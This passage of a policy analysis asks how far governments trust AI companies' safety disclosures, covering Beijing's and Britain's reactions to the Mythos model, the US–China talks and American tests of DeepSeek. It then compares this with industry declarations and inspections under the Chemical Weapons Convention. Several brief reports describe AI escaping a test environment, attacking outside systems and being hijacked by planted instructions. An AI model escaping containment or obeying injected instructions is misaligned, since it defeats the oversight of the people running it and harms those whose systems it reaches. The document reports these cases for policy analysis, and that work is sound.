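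This argument doesn't work for general warnings about how dangerous AI is becoming, because they support the companies' lobbying. The more dangerous the technology looks, the stronger the case for keeping it from China. For example, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months supports both slowing down and chip controls. The prediction also draws mainly on an accident at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor.

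American developers' admission that their models sometimes attack outside systems may fail to reassure Chinese officials, even if the officials fully believe it. If the officials also believe the developers' stated desire for a two-year lead over China, they have two reasons to worry.

### How much evidence there is that trust has fallen

China's foreign ministry and the Global Times attacked Amodei's motives and proposals, but in the published reports of their replies, neither disputed a specific test result or incident. Their criticism doesn't prove that Chinese readers believe Anthropic's disclosures less. To show that advocacy lowers trust, researchers would need to find that readers believe specific claims less because of it.

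| Evidence that would help | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| An experiment in which Chinese specialists judge the same system card with or without the company's views on China | Apparently none |
| A count of how often Chinese institutions rely on Anthropic's documents before and after May 2026, compared with those of a less outspoken company | No systematic count, only scattered examples |
| Chinese officials or researchers rejecting a specific finding because of the company's lobbying | General suspicion of motives |
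| Changes of opinion among Chinese AI researchers | One detailed journalistic account |

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a journalistic account, describes a personal blog post that DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on September 13. Liu said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone, and he compared Anthropic's permanent control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, and Zhang found the reaction on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism.

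Zhang thinks this matters because Chinese technologists felt until recently that they shared ideals with their American counterparts, and are now concluding that the Americans are driven by hostility to China. If so, Anthropic is losing goodwill among the people best able to understand a system card. But people who comment on a viral post aren't a representative sample, and nobody measured their earlier views. Liu distrusts Amodei even though he agrees with him about much of the danger. He expects AI to match or surpass his specialist work within a year and deplores the "cruel arms race."

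Other evidence suggests that Chinese readers still take the technical content seriously. CAICT pointed Chinese companies to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy around the time Amodei was publicly arguing for chip controls, and Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 against Mythos 5 three months after the "2028" paper. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published the same month as Amodei's essay, covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Drafting must have begun before the essay appeared, so the framework is evidence of a shared concern rather than of Amodei's influence.

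Anthropic's financial interests are an alternative explanation for the distrust. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was calling for a slowdown while winning the race. American investors and journalists, who had no reason to take offense on China's behalf, suspected marketing or an attempt to shut out competitors. Chinese experts quoted by the Global Times made the same points. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei, said that AI companies gain policy importance and a higher valuation by making AI look more dangerous than it is. Some of the Chinese distrust would therefore probably remain even if Anthropic stopped talking about China.

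In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci cites research finding that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats. This suggests that Amodei's language could make Americans less willing to accept the cooperation with China that he says a global slowdown requires. Because the research concerns domestic opinion, it doesn't show whether Chinese officials believe Anthropic's system cards.

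A useful comparison would need a similar warning without the lobbying. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in the same season that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, and the quoted passage doesn't mention China or chips. Researchers could show Chinese specialists that passage and Amodei's essay, with names removed from half the copies, and ask how much they believe each claim about the danger. If belief in Amodei's technical claims fell only when readers saw the demands for chip controls, advocacy would be a likely cause. If it fell whenever they saw either company's name, the distrust would extend beyond the lobbying.

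## How governments have acted on or discounted company disclosures

Governments rarely explain how much they believe a foreign company, so the best evidence is what they do after it publishes a disclosure. They may pay attention to the disclosure, believe it, or change a policy because of it. Attention is the easiest to observe, because ministers mention a model in speeches and officials ask for access to it. But a minister can mention a claim to dismiss it, and officials may ask for access because they don't trust the company's account.

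A government can change its policy in response to a company's claim without believing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials see only a 20% chance that a new model is as good at hacking as its developer says. If the developer is right, the model will cause $1 billion in damage that $50 million of repairs to computer networks would prevent. The repairs would save an expected $200 million (0.2 × $1 billion), so the officials should pay for them even though they think the developer is probably exaggerating.

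Reassurance is much harder on the same figures. The repairs are worth paying for if the chance of danger is above 5%, so a company's warning can change policy even if officials find it only slightly credible, while a company's claim that its model is harmless has to leave them at least 95% sure to prevent the repairs.

### Beijing's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said the model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, and had escaped a restricted test environment. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, few Chinese technology commentators openly doubted these claims, even though Claude is sometimes known in China as the "anti-China AI." Some were more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined the company charging businesses for protection from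 the danger it had announced.

Chinese officials were slower to accept the announcement. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that they first suspected Mythos was American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. By mid-May, they had begun to worry that American companies could develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed.

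In June, almost 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms attended a seminar on the financial risks of Mythos, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026). *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that later that month Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called the model a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou's business benefits from alarm about hacking, so his remark is weak evidence of what the government thought.

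The best evidence came in September from Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security. In an article for the internet regulator's journal, Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen cited what the models could do but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. A minister with a large intelligence service apparently accepted the substance of two American companies' claims about their own products, though he may also have relied on other sources, including secret ones.

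In April, Anthropic claimed that its Mythos model was dangerous and that limiting access to selected defenders was the responsible way to handle it. Beijing came to believe that the model was dangerous, but the limits on access did little to reassure it. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, quoted by ChinaTalk, pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos was finding flaws. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access program, would learn about the flaws early, while Chinese firms would have to find them alone. Chinese users can install fixes once they are public, but they remain exposed until then.

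Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report relayed by Semafor. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared the model could become an offensive weapon and resented being denied even ordinary use of it. They were also drafting responses, including sanctions on American AI firms, in case Washington acted first against Chinese ones. Anthropic doesn't operate in China, so sanctions would have cost it little.

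### Britain's own tests

The UK government also took Mythos seriously, but it had its own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag." No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

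The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos did not complete a second simulation involving industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the office computers that came first. The simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks, but concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended ones.

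Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two British ministers sent business leaders a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They based their case on the institute's testing and said the government could make an "independently verified" assessment. They also cited the institute's estimate that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight, which means growing eightfold in a year instead of almost threefold.

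The policy response was modest. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss the threat at board level, install updates and follow existing official guidance. They said these were the same measures recommended against ordinary hackers. A week later, the UK Government called on AI companies to help it build automated defenses for critical networks.

British officials described the finding differently. The ministers called Mythos "substantially more capable" at attacking than any model the institute had assessed, while the communications regulator, Ofcom, told operators of essential services that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws. Both were summarizing the same institute's work, so even a careful government test left room for interpretation.

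The British results were also cited in China. *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, repeats the institute's figures for The Last Ones. A Chinese reader who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating has reason to give a government test more weight, though the institute could run it only because Anthropic had provided the model.

### Governments that asked for access

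Other European governments had little access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies surveyed by Politico, only Germany's said it had begun talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to try the model, The Decoder reports. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the European Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

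European Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco in late May to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and ask for access to it (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The US export order of June 12 then barred foreigners from access to the newer Mythos 5. By September 10, ENISA had access to that model and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

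These requests clearly show that governments were paying attention, but not whether they believed the claims. An agency may need access to check a claim it doubts, or to defend itself if it believes the claim. The central bank and the finance ministers probably wanted access to defend themselves, since they don't evaluate AI models.

Singapore's cybersecurity agency sent formal notices to every operator of critical information infrastructure, asking boards to reconsider their defenses, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Fortune (2026) reports that after the American export order, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Losing access to one American company's model can thus make a country more dependent on another American company.

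### How far Mythos led to the US–China talks

Seventeen days after the Mythos announcement, on April 24, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. After the summit of May 13–15, China announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper article, cites officials who said that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the discussions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue an earlier dialogue but found little interest. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he said.

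Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar explanation. Fudan University quotes him describing the previous month in AI as "a step change in the power of one large language model." In DigiChina, Lee judges that Mythos was "at least partly" responsible for the momentum before the summit.

The talks had other causes too. Chinese experts were asking for them before Mythos became public. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue in January, and that the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. The summit would have taken place anyway, and both governments wanted results to announce. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, moved to an advisory council in March, and economic officials who were already negotiating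 with China took on more of the AI work. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, Bessent's Chinese counterpart in the preparations was a vice finance minister.

China's progress gave Washington another reason to talk. Geopolitechs argues that if Chinese developers were only months behind, restricting Mythos would not keep similar abilities from criminals for long unless China also restricted its own models. The planned topics included attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools, a concern that applies more to downloadable Chinese models than to Mythos, which Anthropic kept closed.

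Washington's position changed most between February and late April, and Mythos best explains why. But the US government did not depend on the published system card, since it could question Anthropic directly and its agencies wanted to use the model. The card and the announcement probably mattered more in Beijing, which had no such access. Without them, Chinese officials would have known much less about why the Americans suddenly wanted to talk.

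The result was also smaller than the alarm might suggest. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* found little sign that the presidents had discussed AI at length. About a week after the summit, China had announced the dialogue, but the United States had issued no matching statement. Disclosure of a dangerous ability helped persuade two worried governments to talk, but it did not reassure either about the other.

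### American tests of Chinese models

The US government can test Chinese models without asking for access because their developers often publish the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some private. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek couldn't see the questions or adjust the answers.

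| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many narratives of the Chinese Communist Party that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading |

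CAISI also produced the jailbreak comparison that Anthropic later cited in its argument for chip controls.

Critics called the evaluation partisan, with reason. Two months earlier, the Trump administration had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, so politicians had chosen at least one of the measures in the table. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued that CAISI had turned ordinary weaknesses of openly published models into a security scare.

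The comparison also has a technical weakness, because CAISI reached most of the American models through their developers' services, which can add protections that a downloaded model lacks. But one of the four, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also had open weights, so not every comparison had this problem. Lutnick's framing doesn't make the measurements wrong, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat those that used public benchmarks. Outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on the private benchmarks, much as they have to trust a company's internal tests.

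Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend heavily on the test used. CAISI reportedly found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. Fortune puts V4 roughly level with models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in February and March 2026, which implies a lag of at most about three months when CAISI's finding became known in early May. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, Geopolitechs gives the best American models 79.2% and the best Chinese models 78.8%. The differences are larger on expert tasks. An American official who wants to defend chip controls and a Chinese official who wants to show that the controls have failed can therefore both cite credible estimates.

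When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* reported that it might match Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities, which worried members of Congress. Z.ai's own later figures showed that GLM-5.2 was far worse than Mythos 5 at the next step of an attack, turning flaws into working exploits. CAISI had the model's weights, so it could run its own tests instead of relying on the press report or Z.ai's figures.

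### What open weights reveal

A government that holds a model's weights can repeat the developer's published tests and add secret ones. It can also remove the model's refusals and train it further on hacking or biology to find out what a determined user could make it do. The developer can't withdraw the model during testing and never learns what the testers were looking for. A government that has only the system card for a closed model can do almost none of this testing.

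The weights reveal much less about the developer. They don't show what data went into the model, what stronger version the company has kept back or which military units are using a copy. CAISI could measure how easily DeepSeek's models were hijacked, but it could not learn from a downloaded file what happens to the data of people who use DeepSeek's own app. Testing is also incomplete, so a poor score never proves that a model is harmless. Governments get the weights only on the day of release, which is too late for any that wanted warning.

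American officials can examine the leading Chinese models in detail because they are openly released, while Chinese officials can't examine Mythos at all. Joint testing could correct this imbalance, but Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts suspect it would be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. They regard deep inspection of a system's inner workings as a red line. Since many Chinese developers already publish their weights, joint testing would mainly risk exposing their training data, code and unreleased models.

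Remarks by former American officials won't have eased that suspicion. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July for continuing the AI dialogue because it lets Washington see China's successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it." Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has said that China would accept mutual exchanges on testing methods and incidents, but would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States defines alone.

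### Britain's test of GPT-6 Astra

Closed models can also be tested if the developer cooperates, and the UK AI Security Institute has gone further with OpenAI's models than it could with Mythos in April. On December 1, 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. Unlike The Last Ones, this network was hardened, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models did original security research to succeed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

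The test was still easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute stated these limits but said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Britain's finding is a rare case of a government body publicly endorsing a foreign company's judgment about its own model. When OpenAI first applied the label to Astra, outsiders had reason to wonder whether it was being careful or advertising. The finding makes the rating more believable in other countries, but it only confirms that the models are dangerous when unrestrained. It does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, which is the part of the company's case that would reassure anyone.

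### The accusation that Chinese firms copied American models

American officials have been much readier to act on American companies' disclosures about Chinese ones. These disclosures accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Three major American developers have reported distillation attacks, according to CSIS.

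Shortly before the May summit, the White House issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns," mainly from China, and asking agencies and AI companies to share intelligence about them. After Moonshot released a model in July said to rival the best American ones, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning developers found to have stolen intellectual property. On September 8, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

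In this case, the government believed the companies and began to change policy. But the companies were domestic, they were complaining about competitors, and their complaint matched what many officials already thought. Washington has also taken up Anthropic's reports on hacking. CSIS accepts Anthropic's November 2025 account that China-linked hackers ran a largely automated espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such operations.

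China's commerce ministry responded to Bessent's threat by promising "all necessary measures," and in September it accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. That defense rejects the claim that the companies did anything wrong but does not deny that they used distillation.

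The accusation should make foreign readers doubt some of these companies' statements more than others. A developer that secretly trained on the outputs of American models has left an important fact out of its account of how it built its own, so its other statements about training data deserve less trust. One example is Moonshot's claim in October that it had removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which only Moonshot can confirm. But testers with the weights can measure how well the finished model hacks, whether or not they trust Moonshot.

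No one has measured whether officials outside the United States came to trust the six companies less. A government that distrusts Washington's motives could read the advisory as part of a trade dispute, especially since the agencies that issued it don't publish most of their evidence. The advisory could not have done much to lower the trust of American officials who already discounted Chinese system cards.

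### Chinese official use of American disclosures

Chinese institutions read what American companies publish. On May 13, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, used Mythos as an example of how fast AI risks were growing. It took its general argument from the *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of scientists. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a university center on international security, cites public statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as signs that the United States and China are converging on the importance of safety. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had earlier recommended American safety frameworks to Chinese companies as models.

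Governments have used company disclosures as evidence of danger, as signs of shared concern and as templates. A foreign ministry seeking reassurance would instead need to judge whether a particular company's safeguards work. No Chinese government agency appears to have published a study that checks the safety claims in an American system card and accepts or rejects them. In an article, Chen accepted that two American models were dangerous but did not discuss the restrictions on who could use them.

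Western governments have said a little more about company disclosures. Britain endorsed OpenAI's risk rating, and the EU's AI Office reportedly found the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient before it sent its formal questions in August. Neither step relaxed any precautions, and there is no clear public case of a government dropping one because a foreign AI company said its model was safe. Officials may rely on such claims in classified assessments, and a government that felt reassured would have little reason to announce it, so the public record probably shows governments' alarm more fully than any trust they have.

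## Industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, bans chemical weapons. Since it took effect in 1997, private chemical plants have supplied information that rival governments use to judge one another. A factory that makes plastics, pesticides or medicines could often also make poison gas or its ingredients, so a government that wants to know whether a rival is rearming has to know something about the rival's private industry.

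The companies report this information to their own government, which then makes a declaration (a formal report under an agreed rule) to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### How chemical companies helped to write the rules

Diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Convention through the 1980s and finished the text in 1992. Few of them knew how chemical plants kept records or what inspectors could learn from the equipment. The Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States and its counterparts in Europe and Japan sent experts to advise them. In September 1989, industry representatives from many countries met officials in Canberra and publicly supported a ban.

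Governments also rehearsed inspections at working plants before they had agreed on the rules. In these national trial inspections, a team acting as foreign inspectors toured a factory, studied its records and reported what it could and could not establish. Britain also ran practice inspections at military sites, which helped develop "managed access," under which a host may cover equipment or switch off a screen but must then answer the inspectors' question another way.

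By taking part, the companies got short routine visits, thresholds that exempted small producers, and protection for trade secrets. They also had a commercial reason to want their countries to join, because the Convention restricts trade in sensitive chemicals with states that have not joined. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the American association campaigned for it and estimated that not joining could cost up to $600 million a year in exports.

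American drug companies, by contrast, opposed routine inspections of their plants under a similar plan for biological weapons, and the US government rejected the proposed verification protocol in 2001. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks formal verification and that violations of it are notorious. Whether an industry helps therefore depends heavily on what inspections would expose and what it would lose without a treaty.

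### Schedules and thresholds

Article VI of the Convention (OPCW text) lets states make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. In return, they must declare the relevant plants every year and admit inspectors, under detailed rules in the treaty's Verification Annex. The most relevant chemicals are listed in three schedules, which UK government guidance (2016) describes as roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

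Another class covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any of the lists. Its purpose, according to American rules reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, is to identify plants capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients.

| Class | Typical contents | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons with little other use, such as sarin | Almost any production, apart from small research amounts | Every declared facility |
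| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with limited commercial use, and some toxic chemicals | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes in one plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

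The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume a chemical, while the Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production. A company that buys phosgene and consumes it therefore has nothing to declare under Schedule 3.

### A plant that makes 45 tonnes of phosgene

Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. Today manufacturers use it to make polyurethane foam, tough plastics and pesticides. A British company that made 45 tonnes of it a year would have to declare the plant, because the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the threshold at 30 tonnes. India's National Authority for the Convention gives the same figure in its *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*.

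The company reports twice for each year of production. In the autumn before, it tells the government that it expects to make more than 30 tonnes, and early in the year after, it reports what it actually made. Under UK government guidance (2025), a site that expects no declarable activity must say so categorically.

Both reports go to the national authority, the government office that collects declarations from firms and passes them to the OPCW. The Convention requires every member to have one. India's national authority is responsible for checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to the explanation of the country's implementing law on Indian Kanoon. An official might notice, for example, that the 45 tonnes don't fit the company's sales of the pesticide it makes from phosgene, and ask the company to explain before sending anything to the OPCW.

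The national authority then combines the company's report with those of other firms. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the forecast for Schedule 3 must reach the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and the report on past activity within 90 days after it ends.

The entry for a plant that makes 45 tonnes of phosgene shows only 30 to 200 tonnes, because the Schedule 3 form requires a range rather than an exact figure. But the state also declares its total national production of each chemical. If this were the country's only phosgene plant, the OPCW could work out the exact amount from that total.

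The plant is below the 200-tonne line, so its phosgene does not make it eligible for a routine inspection. At the end of 2024, 26 of the 400 declared Schedule 3 sites were also below the line. The site could still be eligible for another reason, such as also making 300 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals.

The OPCW mostly has to rely on the British government's word about the phosgene itself. A plant that made 250 tonnes could avoid inspection by reporting 45. Trade records can sometimes expose such a lie, because the importing country also declares its purchases. But companies usually consume phosgene where they make it, so there is usually no trade record to check.

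### What inspectors and other states may see

If the plant honestly reported 250 tonnes, the OPCW could select it for inspection. The government would get five days' notice, and the inspectors would normally have no more than 24 hours at the site. They would compare the declaration with the equipment and records, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Officials from the national authority would accompany them. Guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention includes protecting the plant's confidential information among the escorts' duties.

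At the end of the visit, the lead inspector and the national authority sign a preliminary report, and the company gets a copy. The final report is sent for comment within ten days, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention treats it as a highly protected document.

Other member states see much less. Under the Schedule 2 rules reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, any member can request a list of declared sites. The list names the owners, the plants' main activities and the chemicals, but omits the amounts and the plants' capacity. The Schedule 3 rule is similar, so a foreign ministry could learn that the British company makes phosgene but would not receive its production records or the inspectors' notes.

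The Convention's Confidentiality Annex protects the sensitive information that companies disclose. The OPCW classifies this information by the harm a leak could cause, and staff may see only what they need for their work. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The director-general must investigate suspected leaks and can punish staff, but a company can't hold the OPCW itself liable.

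States also use the same confidentiality protection. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW refers to one of them in its public reports only as "a State Party" because it asked to keep its name secret. Journalists have widely identified it as South Korea.

For most plants, other governments rely on the OPCW's conclusion instead of judging the evidence themselves. A Chinese official who distrusts the US Commerce Department may still believe a team of inspectors from several countries. This reassures other governments only if the OPCW visits enough plants and learns enough at each one.

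### How much the OPCW checks

The table gives the number of sites at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and the inspections in 2025 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

| Class | Declared sites | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 |
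| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 |

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It planned 210 for 2026 and plans to return to 241 in 2027. The director-general warned that poor security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

About 3% of the eligible sites in the two largest classes by tonnage, Schedule 3 and other production facilities, are inspected each year. If every site had the same 3% chance, a plant would have a 26% chance of being inspected at least once in ten years (1 − 0.97^10). Plant managers can't predict when an inspection will come, which gives them some reason to keep honest records, but a company that planned to cheat for a year or two would probably avoid one.

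A declared site is least likely to be inspected in a country with a large chemical industry. For Schedule 3 and other production facilities together, the Convention limits each country to three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites could therefore receive four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 sites could receive 20, or one for every 50. China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, had its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, an average of about 18 a year since 1997.

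The inspections find mistakes. In 2024, 11 of the 200 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three more visits went to sites that turned out not to be open to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. The teams recorded no "uncertainties," the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that they could not settle on site. They took and analyzed samples in only six inspections that year, and relied on records, interviews and observation in the rest.

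### Late, mismatched and missing declarations

About a quarter of declaring states miss the deadline for reporting past activity. Of the 90 countries that declared relevant activity for 2024, 21 filed late, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For 2023, 20 of 88 missed the deadline (OPCW, 2025). Some delays hardly matter, such as Belgium's 2024 report, which was one day late, but Kuwait's was almost a year late. China, Russia and the United States all filed their 2025 reports on time, so lateness is not the main obstacle to reassurance between the largest rivals.

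For 2023, states reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough that both the exporter and the importer had to declare them. The two sides' figures did not match for 567 of these transfers, or 70%. One reason is that governments had no common definition of an import or export. According to the WTO, the Convention's members decided in 2008 to count the physical movement of chemicals across borders, but many mismatches remain. Most are probably clerical errors, but there are so many that a shipment diverted to a weapons program would be hard to spot among them.

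New chemicals and processes create a different gap. In February 2026, five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that chemists can also make. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX but is not on any of the treaty's schedules. The director-general confirmed that using it to kill still counts as using a chemical weapon, because the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose. But a laboratory could make a lethal dose without having to declare it, because the amount would be far below any tonnage threshold.

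States can add chemicals to the schedules but did not do so until 2019, more than a year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020. In 2024, states were still consulting on how to treat biological production processes and highly active drug ingredients.

National laws can also limit inspectors. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. The United States also bars inspectors from sending samples taken on its territory to laboratories abroad. These limits rarely affect a routine visit without sampling. But in a serious dispute, they would leave other governments dependent on American laboratories, and any country could cite them to justify similar limits.

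*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes whether a declaration is correct from whether it is complete. Routine inspections mostly test correctness, because inspectors go to the plants that a state has declared. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, which is separate from its industry reports, shows how long a state can hide what it has not declared. The OPCW has raised 26 issues with that declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open in March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons program. Inspectors made much better progress after the government that made the false declaration fell.

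Any member of the Convention that suspects another of hiding a site can request a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in that member's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says this power plays a crucial role in the Convention's effectiveness, but no state has ever used it. It may have deterred some cheating, though that would be hard to prove. Governments have also been reluctant to make an accusation that could embarrass them if inspectors found nothing. Because challenge inspections are untested, they give states little reason to be confident that declarations are complete.

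In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK nonetheless called industry verification a foundation for "trust among States Parties". That seems fair for the declared industry, but a government worried about a secret military program also needs other evidence, such as its own intelligence.

### Copying the model for AI

In an AI version of this system, developers would report to a national authority, which would submit a declaration to an international body. Regulators in Brussels and California already collect some reports from developers, so the main new step would be sharing information from those reports with other states.

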